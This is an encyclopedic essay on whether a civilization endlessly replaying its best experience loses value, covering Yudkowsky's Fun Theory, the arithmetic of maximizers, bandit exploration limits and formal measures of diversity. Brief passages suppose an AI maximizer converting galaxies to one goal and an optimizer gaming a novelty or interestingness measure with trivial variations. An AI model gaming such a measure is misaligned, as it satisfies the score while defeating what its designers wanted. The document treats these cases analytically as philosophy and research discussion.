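# Futures without boredom or novelty, and the value of variety

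## A civilization that replays its best moment

The replay case is a thought experiment about what makes a future good. A civilization finds the best possible experience and repeats it forever, and nobody suffers or tires of it. Some people think such a future would have lost almost everything worth hoping for. Others see no loss, since each moment is as good as a moment can be. The dispute belongs to the theory of value, the part of philosophy that asks what is good and why. It is related to much older puzzles, such as whether an immortal life would become tedious and what people would do in heaven.

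In *Value is Fragile*, a blog post of January 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks the reader to imagine a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind, he writes, would spend the rest of time, and all the space it could ever reach, "replaying a single highly optimized experience". He argues that boredom is one of several parts of human value whose absence, even alone, would leave the future with almost no worth.

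Yudkowsky also describes a mind that has all the feelings humans most enjoy but doesn't care what they are about. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this is possible. The first example also bears on boredom. That mind feels surrounded by incredible novelty, but Yudkowsky still calls its future boring and repetitive, so in his view a future can be repetitive in a way that matters even if it doesn't feel that way to anyone in it.

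The post gives little argument for any of this. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the full defence runs through about three quarters of his earlier blog posts, and he leaves it for another week. His case here therefore depends heavily on how readers react to the example, and their reactions differ. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reports that various friends of his would accept a future of endlessly repeated optimal experience, though he concedes that he moves in strange circles. He observes that if they would still accept it after careful thought, then by Yudkowsky's standard their ethics would destroy nearly all value. Carlsmith also cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways for a mind to differ slightly from a human one. A reader could agree that the loss of boredom would be a disaster and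 still doubt that small departures from human values are disastrous in general. It is also possible to accept the general claim but doubt that losing boredom would be a disaster, so the replay case needs its own defence.

### What may repeat and what may not

Objecting to all repetition would be absurd, since every life is full of it. Yudkowsky had addressed this difficulty eleven days earlier in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he lists boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the human qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. The post is part of a series on what he calls *Fun Theory*, the study of how to design a future society that people would enjoy living in.

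Yudkowsky points out that nobody should want to become bored with breathing, although it is the same motion for decades. Breathing and cell division are so simple that a creature could not avoid repeating them, and other activities depend on them. At the opposite extreme, thinking and changing one's beliefs to fit the evidence are so general that they can stay fixed while their content constantly changes. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist making a run of discoveries who gets sick of following the evidence and decides to believe whatever people post on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The physicist would escape a kind of repetition but lose the means of discovering anything new.

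Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* until the end of time ought to be boring, even if the pixels have a slightly different colour on every run. On Yudkowsky's account, the recoloured level is still the same level because the player has nothing left to learn from it. To a first approximation, an activity is novel when it contains something learnable that the player's earlier insights do not cover.

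Whether an activity seems repetitive then depends largely on the level at which someone describes it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a conscious chess program that has never felt it was doing the same thing twice, since each game brings new opponents and new positions. Then it gains the power to watch its own code run. Although the games are the same as before, it now sees that for every move of every game it will ever play, it evaluates the position, sorts the possible moves and picks the top one. He calls this a cute little nightmare and does not expect it to come true, partly because he already knows in outline how learning works and has not become bored with learning. A mind that could edit itself might also reasonably exempt its own basic operations from boredom, as humans exempt breathing.

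Some commenters on the post were unconvinced. One asked whether this was the human idea of boring or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they want something new, such as a car, they want it for status rather than to learn from it. He offered no data, and neither did the reader who replied that such lives probably vary more from year to year than they seem to from a distance, and that the same people would find a truly static world unbearable.

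A third reader proposed a simpler rule: people do not get bored with what they do unconsciously, or with what they do only as a means to something else. Players don't tire of pressing the jump button in a Mario game, because they jump only to get through the level. Driving is complicated and much less basic than breathing, but an experienced driver can do it daily without boredom for the same reason. This rule seems closer to how boredom works, and it replaces two exempt categories with one. It still doesn't exempt the replaying civilization from boredom, because the repeated experience is conscious and nobody there is having it for the sake of anything else.

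A poor fit with human behaviour would not be much of a problem for Yudkowsky's rule, because he offers it as an account of how boredom should work in the long run. He expects the emotion people actually have to respond to cruder things, such as predictability and perceived effort. This makes the rule harder to test. If people in an experiment happily replayed a level, or got bored with an activity that was teaching them something, the result would show how the emotion works without refuting the standard he proposes.

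Yudkowsky thinks intelligent species would differ on how much novelty is enough. He imagines aliens who are satisfied by a new shade of pixel, and who each spend their lives on the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever discovered. To a human observer, the whole civilization would be doing one thing. Other aliens might be stricter than humans, and after seeing one day in one person's life would see no reason to look at the rest of humanity. Humans would find them chaotic, since they would never stay with a game long enough to get good at it. Yudkowsky claims that the human standard is the one humans care about, not that it is correct from some neutral standpoint. This leaves open how much humans would go on caring about it if they could change it.

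### Boredom, boringness, novelty and variety

People who seem to disagree about the replay case sometimes mean different things by "boredom."

*The meaning of boredom* quotes a definition of the feeling that psychologists commonly use, from John Eastwood and colleagues: "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". By stipulation, nobody in the replay case feels this. A toy model in the online essay *Against Against Boredom* shows how easily a designer might remove the feeling. An agent moves towards better and better states, and its mood depends on its progress. When it reaches the best state, progress stops, and its mood from then on depends on a constant in its design. A positive constant gives endless bliss and a negative one endless suffering. Humans appear to have a negative constant, since they suffer a great deal from boredom. If only the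 constant mattered, a civilization with the right technology could adjust it and continue the replay.

Boringness is the property of deserving boredom, and an activity might have it even if nobody is bored. In *The quiet alarm* (2015), the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou draws a comparison with Edward Gibson, a 1920s vaudeville performer who let audience members stick pins into him and said that he had never felt pain, apart from headaches. Things still harmed Gibson. He once burned himself on a stove and noticed only because of the smell. Similarly, Elpidorou argues, a person who couldn't feel boredom could sit through the same lecture again and again without complaint, but some situations ought to bore us. Conversely, some people are so prone to boredom that they feel it in situations that most others find interesting and meaningful.

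In *Boredom and Its Values*, Pismenny (2022) considers four accounts of this property, the boring, and rejects them all. If the boring is whatever causes boredom, then nobody can be bored by mistake, whereas fear can be mistaken, as when someone is afraid of a friendly puppy. The second account treats the boring as a matter of taste, as beauty is popularly thought to be, but people do sometimes misjudge works of art. The third equates it with the meaningless, but people can find meaning in a speck of dust if they try. The fourth defines it as whatever is irrelevant to a person's goals, but a lecture that a student needs for an exam can still be dull. Pismenny leaves the property undefined and allows that boredom may be more like a mood, which does not get anything right or wrong.

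Critics of the replaying civilization want to say that its existence is boring although none of its members is bored, but they have no agreed account of what would make this true. A *Book Review* of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar fear about a technologically perfect world, that its inhabitants could feel as much bliss and meaning as they liked but these feelings would be "objectively wrong". Even a sound theory of boringness might not settle what a boring thing is worth. Elpidorou and Gibson (2022), in *Really Boring Art*, discuss Andy Warhol's film *Empire*, which shows the Empire State Building for eight hours and five minutes. They argue that some works of this kind succeed as art because of the way they bore, so a viewer can sincerely call one really boring and also say that he really liked it.

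Novelty depends on a single mind's history. Suppose that a man with no lasting memory relives the same pleasant day, enjoys it afresh every time, and is never bored. Under Yudkowsky's learning test, a thing is novel if it contains something that earlier insights do not cover, so the man's day is novel every morning because he has kept no earlier insights. A replaying civilization could pass the test by wiping its memory after each run, which Yudkowsky surely did not intend. It seems better to count a thing as novel for a mind only if it differs from both what that mind has experienced and what it has learned. On that definition, the day stops being novel on the second morning, even though it still feels new to the man.

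Real amnesia is a partial and less cheerful parallel. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* describes three people with severe memory loss at the Toulouse University Hospital. One of them, who had already been in the same room for some time, said that "all my perceptions feel immediate and novel". Another felt lost. The episodes were brief, and the patients seemed puzzled rather than delighted. These cases show that unchanged surroundings can feel new, though three patients are too few to show what a happier form of forgetting would be like.

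Variety depends on how the things in a life or a world differ from one another, whether or not anyone notices. A world could contain a million people with quite different characters and occupations, each of whom repeats a single day forever. One always finishes the same painting, and another always brings in the same harvest. This world contains a million kinds of day, but none of its inhabitants ever encounters anything new. Someone who objects to the replay case because each mind has stopped learning will think this world is just as bad, while someone who objects because so much of what could exist is missing should think it is much better.

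### What the evidence has to settle

Yudkowsky's case also depends on the distinction between instrumental and terminal value. Something has instrumental value for people who want it for what it brings, as most people want money, and terminal value for people who want it for its own sake. Trying new things is useful because it is how people find out what is good. If that were its only value, a civilization that had already found the best experience would have no reason to try anything else. Yudkowsky thinks that humans evolved a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but that they now value a steady supply of new things for its own sake.

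Other minds need not feel boredom. A maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score on one fixed measure of value. The paperclip maximizer, the stock example, takes whichever action is expected to lead to the most paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that it would explore for as long as exploring was expected to produce more paperclips, and would otherwise repeat the best method it had found. One can ask whether strong optimization leads to a world of repetition, and for which measures of value, without deciding whether such a world would be bad.

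Even if it does lead there, critics still have to explain what the world lacks, given that every moment in it is excellent. In a passage that the *Book Review* quotes, Bostrom distinguishes interest from enjoyment. A reader might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare's works after some decades of study, whereas the enjoyment of a cup of tea renews itself, and the 162,330th cup, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be worth no less than one drunk a century before. The replaying civilization lacks nothing if only enjoyment counts, but if interest counts separately, it may have exhausted that on the first run.

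The same passage from Shakespeare to tea raises the possibility that novelty eventually runs out for everybody. A civilization that prized new things above all might then differ from one that replays its best moment only in when the repetition starts. Bostrom is fairly hopeful even about a life that can grow no further. He compares it to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing under fixed rules. Yudkowsky's standard raises the question of whether anyone could learn anything from the new patterns, or whether they are just recoloured pixels.

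Someone who recoils from the replay case today could come to accept it after learning more and thinking longer, or Carlsmith's friends could come to agree with Yudkowsky. Carlsmith regards the hope that human values will converge in this way as a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If human values do not converge, there may be no single answer to what "we" would lose.

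Philosophers have offered formal arguments and thought experiments about endless or repetitive lives, and religious and contemplative traditions include testimony about states in which nothing changes. Researchers have also run laboratory experiments on boredom and repeated pleasure, surveyed people about how happy they are and what lives they want, and measured how much variety trained artificial systems produce.

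## Why a maximizer settles on one outcome

A maximizer can end up repeating itself even when it can think of alternatives. For one common kind of value measure, repetition follows arithmetically from two assumptions. The first is that value is additive, meaning the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, each counted independently. A second copy of an experience then adds as much value as the first, and so does the billionth. The other assumption is that resources such as energy and time are limited.

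### The cheapest source of value

Suppose a civilization has 1,000 units of resources and can produce three kinds of experience. Each A is worth 10 units of value and uses 5 units of resources. Each B is worth 9 and also uses 5, while each C is worth 3 and uses 1.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| 200 copies of A | 2,000 |
| 200 copies of B | 1,800 |
| 50 of A, 50 of B and 500 of C | 2,450 |
| 1,000 copies of C | 3,000 |

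Replacing As and Bs with Cs improves the mixed plan. Giving up one A frees 5 units of resources, enough for five Cs, which are worth 15 in total, 5 more than the A. Replacing one B with Cs gains 6. Each swap adds value until no A or B remains, so the best plan is 1,000 copies of C.

The same reasoning works for any number of items. Each item produces a certain value per unit of resources, which is 2 for A, 1.8 for B and 3 for C. No plan can be worth more than the budget multiplied by the highest of these ratios, here 3,000. A plan reaches that limit only if it uses the whole budget on items with the highest ratio. If two items tie for the highest ratio, any mixture of them is equally good, so the maximizer has no reason to avoid variety or to prefer it.

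C yields the most value per unit of resources, but anyone who could have only one of the three experiences would choose A. The replay case therefore depends on a further assumption, that all experiences use the same amount of resources. This might hold if the only scarce resource were one mind's time and every experience took an hour. Otherwise the future might contain an enormous number of rather modest pleasures. A small change in the resources an experience requires could also change the whole outcome. If an engineer found a way to produce A with 3 units instead of 5, A would yield 3.33 per unit, and the maximizer would switch all its resources from C to A.

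In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a near-ideal future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) draw the same conclusion on a cosmic scale. They consider "linear" views, on which the value a civilization can achieve grows in proportion to its resources. Each parcel of resources contributes independently, so some arrangement of matter must be the most efficient, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement could be anything from a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube to a whole planet with a history lasting an epoch. The planet's inhabitants might experience a great deal of novelty, and only someone who compared planets would notice the repetition.

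### Finding the best option

So far we have assumed that the civilization knows what everything is worth. A real agent would have to find out, and trying things takes resources that it could have used on the best option found so far. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, describe a doctor who has several treatments for one symptom and doesn't know which works best. She learns from the results of treating patients, but she also wants to cure as many of them as she can. She therefore has to balance exploration, which means trying treatments to learn about them, against exploitation, which means giving the one that looks best so far. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

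In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on exploration. Any learner that does well across all problems of this kind must, in the long run, try each worse option at least ln *T* / *d* times. Here *T* is the number of rounds, ln is the natural logarithm, and *d* measures how quickly results tell the worse option from the best one. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the formula for *d* when every try either succeeds or fails. For options that succeed 50% and 60% of the time, it is

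0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

With a million rounds, ln *T* is about 13.8, so a good learner tries the worse option roughly 680 times. With a billion rounds, it does so roughly 1,000 times. The worse option's share of all tries falls from about one in 1,500 to about one in a million.

Exploration never quite reaches zero because a poor record might be bad luck. A learner that gave up on the better option too early could miss it for all the remaining rounds, and it would lose more reward the more rounds remained. But the chance that bad luck explains a poor record falls exponentially as tries accumulate, so a learner needs only a few more tries to guard against this mistake over a much longer future.

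The figures are approximate because the limit is exact only as the number of rounds approaches infinity. Kaufmann and Garivier warn that the limit can be uninformative over finite periods if the options are nearly equal. Learners can still come close to it. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) notes that researchers have found methods whose losses stay within a logarithmic limit at every stage.

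An agent that settles on one option may not have found the best one. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) quotes a proof that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, even an optimal learner may never finish learning. Further tests can mean giving up some reward now for benefits that come later, when they count for less. A civilization that values later rewards slightly less could therefore repeat its second-best experience forever without making a mistake by its own standard.

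### Would any capable agent get bored?

In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, Tim Tyler objected that Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer was a misleading example. He argued that it repeats itself only because it has run out of things worth searching. While most possibilities remain unexplored, an efficient searcher avoids repeatedly sampling the same region, and Tyler considered this avoidance the main behavioural sign of boredom. He concluded that boredom is a "universal instrumental value", useful for almost any goal. He also thought human boredom is at least partly instrumental, since it depends on the task, and people mostly don't get bored of food and sex.

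Yudkowsky warned against this inference in the post itself. He accepts that every agent has to balance exploration and exploitation, but he regards the human emotion as only one way of doing so, and not the most efficient. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a mind can seek useful information without enjoying discovery or disliking repetition. It can estimate how useful a piece of information would be and look for it whenever the expected benefit justifies the effort. It can also learn that odd-looking patches of ground are worth a quick inspection because they sometimes hide something valuable.

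In the supplement's thought experiment, a superintelligence controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it uses one galaxy and a million years to try every plausible kind, never the same one twice. When further improvements become negligible, it turns the other galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time. It knows that a human would find this boring, but it has no reason to care. It also wouldn't choose to acquire a taste for novelty, because satisfying that taste would use resources that could have gone into cheesecake.

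Tyler and Yudkowsky largely agree about how such an agent behaves during its search. The million years of cheesecake tasting would look like boredom in Tyler's sense. But this kind of boredom ends when the search does, and the replay then begins. Tyler's objection therefore adds variety during the search but doesn't change Yudkowsky's account of what follows.

Tyler's case is stronger as a claim about how real minds acquire their values. The supplement allows that training might turn some of an AI's useful strategies into things it wants for their own sake, as evolution did with human exploration. A commenter on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* predicts more narrowly that trained agents will learn to explore only where exploring increases their reward.

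### When the result fails

The arithmetic and the Lai–Robbins limit both assume that the options stay the same. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) studied options whose payoffs change suddenly at unknown times. They measured a learner's loss against always choosing the option that is currently best. In a fixed world, this loss can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. They proved that with sudden changes, no method can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. A method designed for a fixed world does much worse, because it has almost stopped checking the options it rejected.

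Gradual change also makes exploration more valuable, because old observations become less reliable. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit how much the average payoffs can change in total. If that limit stays fixed however long the problem lasts, the smallest loss a learner can guarantee grows as the number of rounds to the power of two thirds, so the loss per round still shrinks towards zero. If payoffs keep changing at a steady rate, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the loss per round does not shrink to zero. Only this steady change keeps the maximizer from ever settling on one option. Even then, it explores to keep track of the best option, and a sufficiently powerful civilization might stop its surroundings from changing.

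Competition can also make repetition a disadvantage. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to anyone who notices, so the safest strategy is to choose among all three at random. This produces varied moves, though the player is still repeating one strategy. Several maximizers with different goals could also divide the available resources. If none gained by trading, a world with three such agents might contain three endlessly repeated things instead of one.

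If uncertainty about better options lasts, a larger civilization should search for longer. Suppose the civilization with 1,000 units could use 100 of them on a search with a 10% chance of finding something worth 4 per unit. It would have 900 units left with an expected yield of 3.1 each, or 2,790 in total, which is less than the 3,000 it would get from making 1,000 copies of C. With a million units, the same search would raise the expected total from 3 million to about 3.1 million. A civilization would have reason to search forever only if large improvements stayed likely enough to justify the resources used, however many options it had already tried.

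Uncertainty that no search can resolve doesn't produce variety. If the civilization thought C was equally likely to be worth 3 or nothing, it would value C at 1.5 and spend the whole budget on A. A cautious person might divide the budget between A and C, but a maximizer of expected value would not.

The most direct way to avoid this result is to reject additive value, for example by holding that each further copy of an experience adds less than the one before. The maximizer would then move on to other experiences as further copies of C added less value. Not every departure from simple addition has this effect. If value rises with the sum of the parts but can never exceed some ceiling, the plan with the largest sum is still the best, so the maximizer still produces 1,000 copies of C. A ceiling can make a varied plan almost as good as the repetitive one, but variety itself still adds no value.

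### How much the other futures lose

The example shows which plan is best, but not that the others are bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign extinction a value of zero and compare every future with the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. They call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half of that value and "near-best" if it has more than 90%. The mixed plan in the table reaches 82% of the maximum, so it is mostly great. Even a civilization that made only B would reach 60%. If C were worth 300 instead of 3, the mixed plan would reach less than 51% and a civilization that made only B would reach less than 1%. How much a civilization loses by choosing variety depends on how much more valuable the best use of resources is than the others.

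Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best use of resources probably produces far more value than other uses. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers are all very unequal, with a few cases far above the rest, and they suspect that the value of experiences is too. They cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is fairly weak support, since intensity is not the same as value, and the survey did not measure the resources needed to produce an experience. If they are right, though, then on linear views a civilization can come close to the best future only by controlling most of the resources within reach and using them in almost exactly the right way. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future,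 because humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that linear views can seem fanatical. On such a view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a hundred billion free and happy people living in the solar system. The natural remedy is an upper limit on value, but they argue that this usually leaves the target narrow. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that the view is practically linear. If it applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose good and bad have separate but equal limits, and a good future confined to one solar system already gets more than halfway to the limit on good. A similar amount of bad would then get more than halfway to the limit on bad, so a civilization spread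 across the reachable universe could fail to be mostly great because of one solar system's worth of bad things.

The paper identifies one kind of view that a wide range of futures would probably satisfy. It subtracts the bad from the good before applying a limit to humanity's contribution. But the paper calls this view implausible, partly because a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad could move a vast civilization from no better than extinction to near-best.

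Another objection is that many futures seem close to ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people also expect the next improvement in their own lives to make them almost perfectly happy, and raise their expectations once they have it. If the intuition about futures is mistaken, this could explain why, but it doesn't show that the intuition is mistaken. Someone sure that a free and happy world of a hundred billion people had most of the value worth having could reasonably treat that judgment as evidence against linear views.

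Their essay does not assume that the repetitive future is the right one. It says that a civilization could make a mistake by filling the future with nearly identical lives, each excellent on its own, if diversity matters morally. It also suggests that the value of a future might come from multiplying factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A world with almost no diversity would then be worth very little, however happy its people were. On the additive view, the same world would be nearly perfect if each life used resources as efficiently as possible.

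The mathematics cannot settle this disagreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only moral views that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The axioms require preferences between gambles to be consistent, but they don't require the value of a world to be the sum of the values of its parts. A maximizer whose value function favored variety could satisfy all of them, and would settle on one best plan for a varied world. The A, B and C example shows what follows from a value function without showing that the function is right, so it would work equally well if the letters stood for paperclips. People who find 1,000 copies of C appalling can reject additive value or distrust their reaction, depending on how confident they are in additive value.

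## Ways to measure variety and reward it

The smallest change that would stop the maximizer from making only Cs is to give each type of experience diminishing returns. Suppose *n* copies of a type are worth √*n* times as much as one copy, so a hundred copies are worth ten times as much as one. Single copies of A, B and C are still worth 10, 9 and 3, and still use 5, 5 and 1 of the 1,000 available units.

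In the best plan, the last unit spent on each type adds the same amount of value. Under the square-root rule, this happens when spending on each type is proportional to its value squared, divided by its cost. This ratio is 20 for A, 16.2 for B and 9 for C, so the civilization spends about 44% of its budget on A, 36% on B and 20% on C. It gets roughly 88 As, 72 Bs and 199 Cs. The plan is worth about 213, compared with 95 for 1,000 copies of C. The first C still adds the most value per unit spent, but Cs are so cheap that the civilization soon has many, and later ones add little.

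But the answer depends on what counts as a type. If every recoloured version of C is a new type, the best plan is to make one copy each of 1,000 versions. Each scores its full 3 points, for a total of 3,000, the same as 1,000 identical Cs under the additive view. Types can also be too broad. If A, B and C all belonged to one type, and the rule took the square root of their combined value, the civilization would go back to making only Cs.

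### Counting types and allowing for similarity

Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare the diversity of two forests. Many of them use Hill numbers, after Mark Hill, who set out the family in 1973. A Hill number converts the proportions of different types into an "effective number" of types:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Here pᵢ is the proportion of type *i*, and the order *q* controls how much rare types matter. At order 0, the formula counts the types present. At order 2, it gives one divided by the probability that two random picks are of the same type. *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) notes that this is also the expected number of random pairs needed to get a match. As *q* approaches infinity, only the most common type matters.

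The square-root plan scores 3 at order 0, about 2.5 at order 2 and 1.8 at infinite order. Its score falls because more than half of its experiences are Cs. A plan with 100 As and 100 Bs scores 2 at every order, so which plan is more varied depends on *q*. The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe complain in *Diversity* that nobody has explained what *q* represents. They write that it might be a feature of the world or a taste of the person doing the measuring, but they know of no grounds for choosing one value over another. They also object that Hill numbers treat any two things as either identical or completely different.

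Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold dealt with the second objection in 2012. Their formula adds a similarity measure, a rule that says how alike two items are, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical):

D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between types *i* and *j*. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, call (Zp)ᵢ the "ordinariness" of type *i*, meaning its average similarity to an individual picked at random. If different types have nothing in common, a type's ordinariness is its proportion, and the formula gives the Hill number again. At order 2, the result is one divided by the average similarity of two individuals picked at random. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) interprets it as the effective number of completely dissimilar types.

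Suppose a civilization makes a million variants of one experience in equal numbers, each 0.99 similar to every other. Two random picks have a one-in-a-million chance of being the same variant, so their average similarity is 0.99000001, and the variants count as about 1.01 distinct items. Their Hill number would be a million. The choice of order makes no difference because every variant is equally ordinary. However many variants the civilization makes, the score cannot exceed 1/0.99 unless some of them are less alike.

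Leinster and Meckes proved that, for any list of types and similarities, a single mix has the highest diversity at every order, so someone who wanted only to maximize diversity would not need to choose *q*. In a pond with one species of newt and two very similar species of frog, that mix has more newts than either kind of frog. In other cases it leaves some types out altogether. Suppose jazz is 0.8 similar to both blues and classical music, which are 0.4 similar to each other. A world with equal amounts of all three scores 1.29 at order 2. A world with equal amounts of blues and classical and no jazz scores 1.43, the highest of any mix, so maximizing this measure would mean eliminating jazz.

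### Distances and attributes

Economists have mostly studied diversity as a property of a collection in which each item counts once. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, asked what exactly people should maximize if they want to preserve diversity. His idea was that an item adds its distance from its closest relative in the rest of the collection:

V(S) = max over *i* in S of [V(S without *i*) + d(*i*, S without *i*)]

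The formula removes one item at a time until only one is left, and that last item has a fixed starting value. It also generates a family tree whose branches have a total length of V.

Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, applied the formula to the world's 15 species of crane, using distances based on differences in their DNA. The Eurasian crane is 29 units from the whooping crane and 336 from the black crowned crane. Adding Weitzman's starting value of 680 gives the first pair a diversity of 709 and the second 1,016. He found that the whooping crane, though highly endangered, matters less for diversity than one might expect, because it has several close relatives. People may also want to save it for its beauty or majesty, which he regarded as separate benefits that one could add to the value of diversity.

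Nehring and Puppe point out that the formula, oddly, lets an item add more to a larger collection than to a smaller one. In Weitzman's crane data, for example, the whooping crane adds 29 to a collection with only the Eurasian crane. It adds 92 if the collection also includes the black crowned crane, because the whooping crane is further from the black crowned crane than the Eurasian crane is.

Nehring and Puppe's own approach, which they introduced in 2002, avoids this problem. They value a collection by the attributes that its members have:

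v(S) = Σ λ_A, summed over every attribute A that at least one member of S has

The weight λ_A is the importance of the attribute and cannot be negative. Each attribute counts once, however many members share it. To put numbers on their example of whales, rhinoceroses and sharks, suppose each animal's unique features are worth 10 in total, and that being a mammal and being a fish are worth 6 each. A whale and a shark are worth 32 together, while a whale and a rhino are worth 26 because both are mammals.

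These measures agree on extreme cases but not on slight variations. In the table, a single item scores 1, and distance is 1 minus similarity. The variants share attributes worth 0.99, and each has one attribute of its own worth 0.01.

| Measure | A million exact copies | A million variants, 0.99 alike | A million items with nothing in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule, each variant a type | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
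| Hill number | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Leinster–Cobbold number | 1 | 1.01 | 1,000,000 |
| Total branch length | 1 | about 10,001 | 1,000,000 |
| Total attribute weight | 1 | about 10,001 | 1,000,000 |

Trivial differences add up without limit under the last two measures but barely add up under the Leinster–Cobbold measure, and either result can seem wrong. Under that measure, for example, if any two human lives are at least 0.5 similar, all possible human lives count as no more than two. Even after settling how similar everything is, someone who wanted to reward variety would have to decide which result is less absurd.

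### Diminishing returns in general

Both the square-root rule and the attribute approach are examples of submodular functions. These assign a value to every collection in such a way that an item never adds more to a collection than to a smaller part of it. If A is part of B, and *x* belongs to neither, then

f(A with *x*) − f(A) ≥ f(B with *x*) − f(B).

The crane example violates this condition. *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies* (Nehring and Puppe, 2003) shows that a function has non-negative attribute weights exactly when it satisfies a stronger version of the condition and adding items never lowers its value.

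Submodularity does not guarantee variety. If the two sides are always equal, value is additive, meaning that an item adds the same amount whatever else exists. Researchers use submodular functions largely because submodularity makes it easier to choose a good collection from a large set of options. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that finding a good collection would ordinarily take computation that grows exponentially with the number of options.

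Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, used such functions to pick sentences for summaries of news and other documents. Their program groups similar sentences into clusters, adds up the importance of the chosen sentences in each cluster, and takes the square root of each total. Suppose it has already chosen a sentence of importance 4. A second sentence from the same cluster, of importance 9, would raise the score by √13 − 2, or about 1.6. A sentence of importance 4 from a new cluster would raise it by 2, so the program picks that one.

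A simple method is to keep adding whichever item raises the score most. Lin and Bilmes note that, for a fixed number of items, this method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score if the scoring function is submodular and adding items never lowers the score. A civilization with the right value function of this kind wouldn't have to compare every possible future, but the guarantee is useless if the function rewards the wrong things.

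### Choosing and gaming a similarity measure

Weitzman expected complaints about his genetic distances and answered that critics should propose better ones, because anyone who can't say how different two species are has little hope of defining the diversity of fifteen. This is a fair reply for cranes, whose DNA can be compared, but it is harder to say what should be compared for experiences. Two evenings at the opera might sound nearly identical but mean quite different things to the listener.

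Even when people agree on how to measure the distance between items, they still have to choose a scale. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a formula for converting distance into similarity, e^(−uD), where D is the distance and *u* is the scaling factor. A million variants, each at distance 1 from every other, count as about 1.01 distinct items if *u* is 0.01, 2.7 if *u* is 1, and 21,600 if *u* is 10. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) makes a similar point about novelty. If there are more possible objects than anyone could ever encounter, a measure of how unfamiliar an object is depends completely on how one groups or smooths the possibilities.

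Attribute weights require even more choices. Twenty kinds of experience have 1,048,575 possible attributes, one for every group of kinds that might share something, but only 190 pairs. It would be much easier to ask how different the members of each pair are, but Nehring and Puppe show that this can miss something important. Their example uses strings of zeros and ones, which could stand for whether a life includes music, friendship, travel and discovery. Each of the following worlds contains four lives:

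| First world | Second world |
|---|---|
| None of the four | None of the four |
| Travel and discovery | Travel and discovery |
| Music and travel | Music and travel |
| Friendship and travel | Music and discovery |

Nobody in the second world has a friend, but a measure based only on the number of differences between pairs of lives gives both worlds the same score, because in each world any two lives differ in exactly two respects.

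A powerful optimizer would look for gaps like this, and for trivial changes that the measure counts as large. If the measure compared images pixel by pixel, a civilization could put a different pattern of static behind each C. If this reduced the measured similarity of a million variants from 0.99 to 0.001, their Leinster–Cobbold number would rise from 1.01 to 999, although their inhabitants might hardly notice the difference. *OMNI* (2023), a paper on machine learning, warns that an agent can exploit a measure of novelty by producing many superficially different but trivial solutions. It proposes using AI models trained on large amounts of human text to judge what people would find interesting. Such a model might rate the static as uninteresting, but an optimizer rewarded for high ratings would have an incentive to find things that the model wrongly rated as interesting.

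### Quality, variety and misery

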